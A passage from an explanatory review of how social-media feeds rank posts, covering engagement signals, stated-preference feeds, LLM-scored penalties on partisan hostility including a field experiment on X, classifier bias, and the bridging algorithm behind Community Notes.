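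The two pulls affect the timing of visits differently, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that a statistical method can separate them given enough visits. The platform can then rank posts by the α₂ part alone. In their simulations, ranking this way gave users the highest value possible, while ranking by engagement gave roughly half as much once the two selves' tastes conflicted even slightly.

All of these results come from synthetic data generated by the same model that the method assumes. One simulation used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits for a single user, or about 280 years of use at ten visits a day. A real platform would have to pool data from many people, which the simulations didn't test. The method also fails when impulsive pull lasts as long as value, and it leaves out long-term addiction, where people return regardless of how good their visits are.

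Quarrels are a problem for the same reason. Someone who has replied angrily to B may come back for days to see who has answered, and the method would count those visits as evidence that B was valuable. Ranking directly for retention is even cruder because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform can raise its number of daily users by making each session tempting enough to trigger the next.

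### Inferring value from rare signals

Clicking some buttons is almost like answering a survey. Twitter let users click "See less often" on a notification that recommended a tweet, and Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, assumed that nobody who clicked it had valued the tweet. They used this assumption and three days of Twitter's data to estimate how likely it was that a user valued a tweet, given each other action the user might take on it. Before any action, they assumed a 50% chance that the user valued the tweet.

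The answers depended heavily on what the researchers assumed about why people act. Users often open a notification before rejecting it, which the researchers overlooked in their first workable model but accounted for in the full one.

| User's action | Estimated chance the user valued the tweet, first model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
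| Clicked a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

In the first model, clicking on a notification counted as evidence against it, because people who clicked "See less often" had usually also clicked on the notification. Once the model included the link between these two actions, the same data made clicking on a notification count in its favour.

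With this method, a company doesn't have to invent a weight for each action, and it can account for combinations of actions. However, the method's estimate for replies is hard to reconcile with later evidence from X, where Epstein and colleagues found almost no relation between people's values and the posts they replied to. People who object to a tweet may reply to argue with it without using "See less often", and the method would then count their replies as approval. Milli, Belli and Hardt mainly checked whether the order of the actions looked sensible. They recommend further tests, such as comparing the estimates with survey answers and checking whether users complain or leave.

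Facebook has used rare negative signals more directly. An internal analysis from 2022, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. When Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, "viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common, and the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%. This is better evidence on divisive posts than the Reels test, because the company measured inflammatory content itself. Campaigners can use negative feedback buttons against opponents, so some platforms cap the effect of reports and hides, or give less weight to users who abuse them.

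### A feed built from users' own answers

In their 2023 audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues did not have to predict what users would say they wanted, because participants had told them, for each of about 20 posts, whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers scored a post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then built each person's feed from the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

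They also tried a variant that subtracted 0.5 from the score of any post expressing animosity towards a political out-group. The table compares both with Twitter's engagement feed. Each figure is the difference from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Engagement feed | Stated preference | Stated preference with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
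| Author expresses out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Post leans strongly left or right | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of the out-group after reading | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The plain stated-preference feed removed most of the engagement feed's extra anger and hostility, but it showed no less of either than the chronological feed. The large gain in the last row is partly automatic, because the researchers chose posts using the same answer reported in that row.

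The stated-preference feed reduced hostility almost entirely by showing people fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, making up 33% of political posts, compared with 34% in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings towards the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between the feeds.

The penalty halved that 33% to 17%, and it did so without reducing how much people wanted the posts they saw. Its size explains how. The answers are a whole point apart, so subtracting half a point can never push a wanted post below one the reader is indifferent to. It only settles ties. The invented posts show this for three readers:

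| Reader's answers | Stated preference: A, B | With penalty: A, B | First with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | A |
| Is indifferent to A, wants B | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | B |
| Wants A, doesn't want B | 1, −1 | 1, −1.5 | A |

Only the first reader's feed changes, because it now shows A instead of choosing at random. Such ties were common. Participants wanted about 64% of the posts they rated, or roughly 13 out of 20, and the feed had ten places. The penalty could therefore replace up to three hostile posts in a typical feed with civil posts that the reader wanted just as much. It applied to attacks on either side, so the feed no longer kept hostility towards the out-group merely because readers tolerated it. The penalty also did not increase the share of posts from the reader's own side.

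A platform would find this hard to copy because it would have to use predicted answers. These are fractions such as 0.71 and 0.68, which hardly ever tie, so any penalty large enough to matter would sometimes put a less wanted post above a more wanted one. Predicted answers are also much less accurate than real ones. If the correlation between the two were 0.2 and the gain shrank in proportion, the 1.1 in the table would become about 0.2. This is only a rough estimate, but it would still be more than the engagement feed achieved.

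It also matters that the pool had only 20 posts, about half of them from the engagement feed. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side if they were offered more of them, and a platform with thousands of candidate posts could test this. Milli and colleagues did not preregister a prediction for this exploratory part of the study, and nobody used the resulting feeds.

### Do stated preferences deserve more trust than behaviour?

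Surveys can probably identify what a particular reader would rather not see. Users said they did not want 22% of the political posts in Twitter's engagement feed, against 16% in the chronological one, and a formula based on clicks and replies could not detect the difference. Random surveys are also harder to manipulate than likes or reports, because a campaign can't choose when the question will appear.

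A survey answer given in a second while scrolling may still come from the impulsive self. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues defines welfare as whatever the reflective self wants, but it doesn't establish that a survey measures those wants. For example, a person answering Meta's question about returning may correctly predict that they will come back to something they wish they could leave alone.

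Political hostility is a deeper problem because some of it seems to be what people want on reflection. Milli and colleagues discuss a study by Agan and colleagues of groups defined by race or religion on Facebook. It found that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group than ranking by stated preference did, which is consistent with favouring one's own group on impulse. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case more careful answers from users would not remove it.

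Users might judge posts differently if asked a different question. Facebook has asked users whether a post is "good for the world", and its analysts found that posts with very high reach did worse than average on that measure. This question prompts readers to consider the people a post attacks, which "Do you want to see this?" does not. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until an innocuous one justifies a demotion it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A platform that uses the 0.5 penalty is more open about its judgement, because it explicitly counts hostility against a post even when the reader wants to see it, and has to defend that choice as its own.

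## How can a ranking penalise divisive posts?

A platform can count hostility against a post by adding one more term to its ranking formula. A model rates each post's divisiveness, D, from 0 to 1. The platform multiplies that rating by a weight, c, and subtracts the result from the engagement score, S:

Penalised score = S − cD

With a weight of 1 for likes and 10 for replies, the invented posts A (the explanation of a housing bill) and B (the attack on the other party's voters) scored 0.20 and 0.46. Suppose the model rates A's divisiveness at 0.1 and B's at 0.9, and the ranking subtracts c times this rating from each post's score. B leads by 0.26 on engagement and its divisiveness rating is 0.8 higher, so A ranks above B once c exceeds 0.26 ÷ 0.8 = 0.325.

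| Weight c | A (D = 0.1) | B (D = 0.9) | A if misclassified (D = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.325 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

In the last column, the model misclassifies A as an attack. Both posts then lose the same amount, so B keeps its lead of 0.26 at every weight, and a heavier penalty only pushes A further below the rest of the feed. Even with a smaller error, such as a rating of 0.5 for A, c would have to exceed 0.65 before A came first.

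The right size for c also depends on the scale of the engagement score. With X's August 2026 weights, the two posts score 0.10 and 0.23, half as much as before, so the threshold also halves, to about 0.16. A platform that changes its engagement weights therefore has to reset the penalty.

A penalty is one of several ways to act on the same rating:

| Design | Rule | Effect on post B |
|---|---|---|
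| Penalty | Subtract points in proportion to divisiveness | B falls, but enough predicted engagement can still put it first |
| Removal | Delete posts above a set level of divisiveness | B disappears, however many people would reply to it |
| Cap | Allow, say, two divisive posts in every 20 | B keeps its place unless two others rank above it |
| Tie-break | Use divisiveness only to choose between equal scores | B stays first, because 0.46 and 0.20 are not tied |

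Even with a penalty, B can return to first place if its predicted engagement rises enough. At c = 0.5, this would happen if the predicted chance of a reply rose from 4% to just over 5.4%, which could happen after the user had argued in the replies to a few similar posts.

### Turning a survey scale into a ranking term

The formula doesn't specify how to measure divisiveness. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) propose borrowing a measure from social science in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. To build a "societal objective function", they turn a scale that researchers have already tested into a rating guide for people, then turn the guide into instructions for a language model.

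Their example is an eight-component scale of antidemocratic attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues had used in a study of 32,059 people. The last column of the table shows how well GPT-4's ratings of posts agreed with those of human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Component | Meaning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 0.81 |
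| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles to help one's party | About 0 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other party's supporters | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic conduct to elect one's own side | 0.32 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working with the other party | 0.69 |
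| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.61 |
| Social distance | Avoidance of personal contact with the other party's supporters | 0.69 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Doubt about facts that suit the other party's view | 0.51 |

The original scale measures what people believe, so Jia and colleagues instead asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two researchers rated every post from 1 to 3 on each of the eight components and added up the ratings, for a total between 8 and 24. For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post with neither got 1, a post with one got 2, and a post with both got 3.

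GPT-4 then received the same definitions and criteria. On 200 posts not used to develop the instructions, its totals correlated at 0.75 with the human totals. It did worst on support for undemocratic practices. Human raters found none in 99% of the posts, but GPT-4's rating matched theirs only 72.5% of the time, so it wrongly detected such support in about a quarter of the posts. The instructions may be part of the cause, since they assign a 2 to any post with name-calling or emotional language, even if the post shows no support for such practices. The error had little effect on the overall order because this component added little to most totals.

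Jia and colleagues tested the ratings on an imitation social network filled with real political posts from Facebook. They randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds or to no feed. Those with a feed spent about seven minutes on it, and everyone rated their feelings about the other party. The table compares each group with people who saw the posts in order of engagement.

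| Feed | Difference in animosity (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Antidemocratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Chronological | −4.8 |
| Balanced between left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Moving hostile posts down helped, but so did showing posts in time order, and seeing no political feed had the largest effect. The result is clearer evidence against engagement ranking than for moving hostile posts down. Warnings made people feel that the site threatened free speech, while moving or replacing posts did not. Participants could see the warnings but could not easily notice a change in the order.

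In a second experiment with 558 people, a feed that used GPT-4's ratings reduced animosity by 5.5 points, almost as much as the 5.9 points for one that used human ratings. In both experiments, the effect came mainly from people with weak party loyalties. Every post was political and participants took the survey immediately afterwards, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed.

### The field experiment on X

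Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to people's own feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025. Their 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans in the United States who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the design and results in detail.

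X was not involved in the study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it appeared on screen. One model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 checked each of these for the eight components. The extension flagged a post if it expressed at least four of them. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) gives calls for violence and for jailing the other party's supporters as examples of what the tool looked for. Before the feeds changed, about a third of the political posts participants saw met this threshold, and these made up 10.6% of all the posts they saw.

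The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the treatment group had an unchanged feed for three days, then saw flagged posts lower down for a week. In the other, the extension added flagged posts taken from the feeds of participants with the same politics.

The extension had no access to X's ranking scores, so it could not subtract a penalty from them. Instead, it moved each flagged post down by 10 times its position times the number of components it expressed. A post in third place with five components would drop 150 places. Participants saw a median of 94 posts a day, so many would never have scrolled that far, and their exposure to flagged posts fell by 91.2%. For most readers, a penalty this large has nearly the same effect as removal, although Chenyan Jia, who also worked on this study, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms'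 hidden political power*) that the team removed nothing because it was wary of censorship concerns.

The table compares each treatment group with its control group. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
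| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All eight differences were statistically significant. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Calm and excitement did not change, and the effects on anger and sadness no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment.

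Comparisons with chronological feeds could not provide this kind of causal evidence, but the experiment didn't fully isolate the effect of hostility. About a third of political posts were hostile enough to move, so people in the first experiment probably also saw fewer political posts, which could explain part of their change.

The researchers compare two degrees to about three years of change in American attitudes, which describes the size of the effect and not how long it lasts. Feelings about the other party had a standard deviation of about 22 degrees among Jia and colleagues' participants, so two degrees is a little under 0.1 SD. Nyhan and colleagues found no effect from showing Facebook users less like-minded content, but they could rule out only effects above 0.12 SD. The two results are therefore compatible, even before allowing for the different treatments.

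The thermometer ratings also could not show whether affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing party, had changed. According to the data files the team released in 2025, participants rated both parties before the experiment but only the opposing party afterwards. If warmth towards their own party had also risen by two degrees, the gap would have stayed the same.

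Participants shown fewer flagged posts opened X about as often as the control group, 1.49 times a day against 1.53. They liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, against 4.96%, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a fall of a sixth in likes would matter to a platform if it were real. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the *Science* article, describes a slight drop in time spent and likes, whereas the earlier version reported no significant change. In both experiments, the group that saw less hostility liked and reposted less, so a small loss of engagement is plausible.

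Flagged posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts, although political posts as a whole attracted more than non-political ones. This complicates the claim that engagement ranking rewards hostility itself. On these figures, replacing a hostile political post with a civil one might reduce engagement only a little, while replacing it with a non-political one might reduce it more.

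The participants used X in a desktop browser and had feeds that were at least 5% political. Two-thirds were Democrats. Nobody yet knows what happens after months of such a feed. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello told Scientific American (*Algorithms really do create political polarization*) that the effects might fade or compound. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings from one platform may not apply to another.

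### Removing the reward for comments and shares

In 2021 Facebook began using a cruder method that needs no measure of hostility. It reduced the weight on predicted comments and shares, but only for political posts. The tests started in a few countries, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a Meta company post with updates up to 2025, says these predictions were given "less weight", but Cunningham and colleagues quote a Facebook statement about taking away "all weight".

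Without the reply term, the invented posts are scored on likes alone. A then scores 0.10 and B 0.06, so A comes first. The method works here because B's score depends on replies, and there is evidence that real posts often resemble B. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing party drew especially many comments and angry reactions.

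The drawback is that the penalty applies to all political posts. Post A loses half its score although it attacks nobody, and a holiday photograph with the same predicted likes and replies would keep its 0.20 and rank above it. But a hostile post that gets many likes from the author's own side would keep most of its score.

Facebook's aim was to show less political content. Stepanov and Gupta report that the change reduced political content in feeds and that people in the tests saw less content they did not find valuable. They do not report its effect on hostility or on how supporters of different parties feel about each other. They warn that publishers of public affairs content might lose traffic. In January 2025 Meta announced a new approach to political content, and Facebook users can now choose to see less of it through a setting.

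### Hard cases for the definition

A scale built for surveys can misfire on posts, and applying the published criteria to three invented examples shows where.

A ranking that penalises divisive posts could also penalise accurate reports of misconduct. If a newspaper accurately and soberly reports that a governor closed polling stations in areas that vote for the other party, a careful rater would give the report the lowest score, because it contains no name-calling and supports nothing undemocratic. But the guide asks what a post would *promote* in its readers, and a true account of abuse may well make them dislike the governor's party. A model that applied the question literally would therefore penalise the report. Quotation adds another risk, because the extension on X passed quoted text to the model along with the post. Someone who quoted a threat in order to condemn it depended on GPT-3.5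 to distinguish the threat from their own words.

Suppose a member of a religious minority posts a furious account of being harassed at a party's rally but insults nobody. Emotion alone would raise the post's rating for partisan animosity from 1 to 2, and under the instructions given to GPT-4, it would also raise the rating for undemocratic practices from 1 to 2. The total would be at least 10, against 8 for a calm post, so Jia and colleagues' feed would rank the account lower for its tone. The rule on X was more lenient because it required four components. The post could still reach four if the writer said that they no longer trust people, avoid that party's supporters, resent them and doubt what they say, though some of that is ordinary caution after harassment.

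A polite post might claim, with invented figures, that the other party won the last election through forged ballots. It would count as a biased evaluation of politicised facts, and perhaps as support for undemocratic practices. The rule on X requires more than two components, so the post would keep its place in the feed. A polite lie about the cost of a housing bill might not match any component. A penalty on hostility doesn't measure accuracy, so a ranking meant to reduce both hostility and falsehood needs a separate term for each.

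The four-component rule also misses simple insults. If B only calls the other party's voters idiots, it may express partisan animosity and none of the other components, so the extension would leave it at the top. Lowering the threshold would catch B, but also more of the testimony. The scale also focuses on American parties, so a plainly divisive post that attacks an ethnic group without mentioning a party may score low on most components.

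### Does the classifier treat everyone alike?

Before the experiment on X changed anyone's feed, GPT-3.5 flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. These figures alone don't show whether the difference reflects what the two groups were seeing or a bias in the model. Either way, the penalty would have moved a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds.

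Related work on content moderation gives some reason to suspect the model. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how often language models flagged harmless text after the researchers added a short prefix on a given topic. With GPT-3.5, a prefix about Republicans raised the false-alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points and one about Democrats by 0.4. The increases were 1.1 and 0.2 points for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and 0.2 and zero for GPT-4. These effects are small enough that they could explain only part of a five-point gap, and the task differed from rating antidemocratic attitudes.

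Instructions can shift a model much further. For *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers told models to adopt left-wing or right-wing personas and then to identify hate speech. The largest model they describe, Llama-3.1-70B, showed the clearest split:

| Persona | Posts about Democrats labelled hateful | Posts about Republicans labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 65% | 56% |
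| Right-wing | 49% | 68% |

Each persona was more likely to label a post hateful when it targeted the persona's own side. In a smaller version of the model, however, left-wing personas labelled more posts hateful whichever party was the target. Platforms don't have to give their classifiers personas, but the results show that a few words of instruction, which users would never see, could make a penalty favour one party. They also give no reason to expect a larger model to be more neutral.

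Classifiers can also misjudge posts because of their dialect. Two 2019 studies, one by Sap and colleagues and one by Davidson and colleagues, found that classifiers for hate speech and abusive language disproportionately flagged posts in African American English. A penalty with the same bias would demote harmless posts in that dialect. Jia and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a model misinterprets how a community expresses feeling and misses antidemocratic speech from that community. Their check on 200 political Facebook posts measured agreement for each component and can't show whether GPT-4 makes either error. A platform would therefore need to repeat the check for every language and community in which it applied the penalty.

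Jia and colleagues recommend that companies first test feeds based on human ratings, then monitor the model's ratings closely once it takes over. They also call for safeguards against authors who hide instructions to the model in their posts. For bias between groups, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), another study of political personas and hate speech, suggests tests with matched targets. A tester could change only the party's name in B. If the two versions get different ratings, the difference comes from the party's name, not the hostility. A model that passed could still flag more posts in one party's feeds, because the posts themselves may differ.

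## Can a ranking reward posts that opposed groups both value?

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. A penalty on hostile posts works only if a model can recognise hostility, but bridging-based ranking uses data on who approves of a post rather than its text, so it can also work in languages for which a platform has no good classifier.

Ovadya and Thorburn define the goal of bridging as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, which leaves room for continued disagreement and productive conflict. By their definition, a feed is bridging to the extent that it causes these improvements. Platforms can't observe trust post by post, so they need a proxy. One is diverse approval, meaning approval of a post from people who would normally disagree with its author. A post could win diverse approval without making anyone trust the other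 side more, so a platform that uses this proxy still has to check the feed's effects. Ovadya and Thorburn also cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so even a successful feed might improve one part of the relationship between groups and damage another.

Ranking by diverse approval is different from showing people more opposing views. A feed could do the latter by showing post B, the invented attack on the other party's voters, to those voters. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that this helps, because some research suggests that indiscriminate exposure to the other side's posts makes relations worse. Ranking by diverse approval would favour B only if the voters it attacks approved of it.

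### Combining the approval of two groups

Suppose post A explains a housing bill, and 30% of left-wing readers and 25% of right-wing readers approve of it. Post B attacks right-wing voters, and 70% of left-wing readers but only 2% of right-wing readers approve of it. Which post ranks higher depends on how the platform combines these figures.

| Rule | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.275 | 0.36 | B |
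| Minimum (the lower of the two figures) | 0.25 | 0.02 | A |
| Geometric mean (the square root of their product) | 0.27 | 0.12 | A |

With the average, enthusiasm on one side makes up for rejection on the other. The minimum ignores everyone except the less favourable group, so if left-wing approval rose from 30% to 90%, A would still score 0.25, while its geometric mean would rise to 0.47. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so an increase from 2% to 4% in one group counts as much as an increase from 35% to 70%. An author who already has one side's support therefore gains most by winning over a few people on the other.

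These rules differ in how much influence they give small groups. If left-wing readers made up 90% of users and the platform averaged over all users, B would score 0.63 and A would score 0.30. The minimum and the geometric mean would not change, because they give each group the same influence whatever its size. A platform could weight the geometric mean by group size, but B would then overtake A once left-wing readers made up more than about 75% of users.

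Giving every group equal influence can in effect give a small group a veto. Suppose the platform also counts a small religious minority as a group, and that 1% of its members approve of A and 10% approve of B. A's lowest approval rate in any group falls to 0.01, while B's stays at 0.02, so ranking by the minimum puts B first. Ranking by the geometric mean also puts B first, by 0.11 to 0.09. If the platform had not counted the minority as a group, its members' objections would have had almost no effect.

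Small groups also supply few ratings. If 25% of a group would approve of A but only five of its members have rated it, there is a 24% chance that none of the five approved. Under either rule, A would then score zero. A platform can wait for more ratings, but the delay is longest for posts that need a small group's approval.

The results of public consultation software also depend on how participants are grouped. Polis, which Taiwan has used to consult citizens on digital policy, sorts participants into two to five clusters by how they vote on one another's statements. It then highlights statements with support in every cluster, so the number of clusters determines which groups' disagreement can keep a statement from being highlighted.

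### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes does not use clusters. On X, volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and an algorithm selects which notes to publish. The program began in January 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch and at first published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. On 28 February 2022 it switched to a bridging algorithm. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes that algorithm in full.

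The algorithm doesn't know anyone's politics. It has only a very large table of raters and notes, mostly empty, and it looks for the numbers that best predict the ratings in it:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- μ is the baseline, the general tendency of ratings to be helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for people who call most notes helpful.
- iₙ is the note term, the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else.
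- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The original version worked in four steps:

1. Drop notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Fit the formula to the remaining ratings and give each note a provisional label.
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with authors of too many unhelpful notes.
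4. Fit the formula again. Publish notes with a note term of at least 0.40, mark those at −0.08 or below as not helpful, and leave the rest as "needs more ratings".

The algorithm fits the formula with a penalty on large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for the note term as for the viewpoint factors. The algorithm therefore attributes support for a note to viewpoint where it can, and only approval that viewpoint doesn't explain raises the note term much.

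For example, suppose μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for every rater, left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, and these numbers stay fixed. The table gives the results for three invented notes under the penalties X now uses.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note term | Note's viewpoint | 84% rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 left and all 10 right say helpful | 100% | 0.48 | 0 | Publish | Publish |
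| All 17 left say helpful, all 3 right say not | 85% | 0.14 | −0.50 | Publish | Hold back |
| 16 of 20 left and 16 of 20 right say helpful | 80% | 0.41 | 0 | Hold back | Publish |

For the note in the middle row, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.14 + 0.50 = 0.94 for a left-wing rater and 0.3 + 0.14 − 0.50 = −0.06 for a right-wing one. Both are close to the actual ratings of 1 and 0, so viewpoint accounts for nearly all of the note's support. If 20 left-wing contributors rated a note helpful and nobody else rated it, we couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether the note was good or merely left-wing. The penalties make the model favour the second explanation, so the note gets a note term of only 0.11.

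The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that add nothing to its score. With 20 ratings instead of 40 and the same 80% approval on both sides, the note in the last row would score 0.35 and stay hidden.

The main model's threshold was still 0.40 in 2026, according to Laprevotte and to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes X staff. A note must also have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 and pass further checks. Since late 2025 X has run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so a note no longer has to score 0.40 in the main model to be published.

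X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can test these claims. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the algorithm and matched 99.7% of X's decisions, although the great majority were "needs more ratings". Meta built its own system from X's code but has not disclosed a threshold. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a company page updated in September 2026, the system publishes notes only in the United States, and Meta is testing it in 16 Latin American countries.

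### Does bridging select better notes?

Bridging outperformed the 84% rule in Twitter's own tests. In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues showed some Twitter users misleading tweets with notes and showed others the same tweets without notes. Notes chosen by the bridging algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the other notes, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

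In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was only 26%. The team had used the first survey to choose the algorithm, which may have inflated that survey's result, and the second survey included some notes that scored too low for publication. In later experiments on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Those experiments compared notes with no notes, so they don't show how much of the effect came from bridging.

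An outside comparison is less conclusive. For *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the 2022 switch and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The switch may also have changed how contributors treated one another. Bertani and colleagues measured how neatly contributors divided into two hostile camps, on a scale where 1 is a perfect division. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, so disagreements followed a two-camp split less closely, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The program was growing at the time, and the study has no control group, so bridging may not be the cause. The pattern did hold among contributors active in both periods.

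Evidence that the notes are accurate is encouraging but narrow. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. X also asks some users to rate randomly chosen notes, which avoids the bias of people who seek out notes on subjects they care about. About 91% of these users' ratings of published notes were "helpful". But a helpful rating doesn't show that a note is accurate, because raters can share a mistaken belief.

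### Few notes, and late ones

Most notes never appear. By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes on X. Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9% were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful and 88.1% needed more ratings. X published 10.7% of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data from November 2025 to August 2026. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives a figure of about 6% for Meta.

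The Oversight Board cites a study which found that users never saw the note on 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate one. Some of these notes may have divided raters, but many probably just lacked ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had met all of the main model's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would reach it if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings that counted after their first day.

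Bertani and colleagues report that published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, although a post typically collects half its reposts within about six hours. Bridging causes only part of this delay. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that it took a median of 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Randomly selected raters found them helpful in 86% of ratings, against 91% for X's published notes overall. The rule could improve coverage much more than speed, since it was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours for notes that both systems published.

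Requiring agreement also affects which subjects receive notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of crowd fact-checking in several languages, warns that bridging favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect contentious claims that can be checked. Evidence given to the Oversight Board fits this concern: about half the notes in one analysis concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. In another analysis cited by the Board, only one of 1,060 posts by five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 Southport riots in Britain received a note. That figure doesn't show whether raters disagreed about the notes or nobody wrote them in time.

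### Can organised groups fake or block agreement?

Bridging makes crude vote-stuffing less effective, because a thousand ratings from one side add little to the note term, but organised groups can still block notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the algorithm keeps recalculating as ratings arrive, so a published note can later disappear. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became visible about three hours after a contributor proposed it. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but ordinary ratings could also have lowered the score.

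Groups may also be able to fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated accounts could make some lower-quality notes appear to have broad support, and X has since added defences.

A rule that makes notes harder to suppress can also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes published. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current system, but only 5.6% with the new rule added. However, the new rule raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts acting together could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. A platform might accept this trade-off if it worries more about organised groups censoring notes than about false notes being published.

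### From notes to whole feeds

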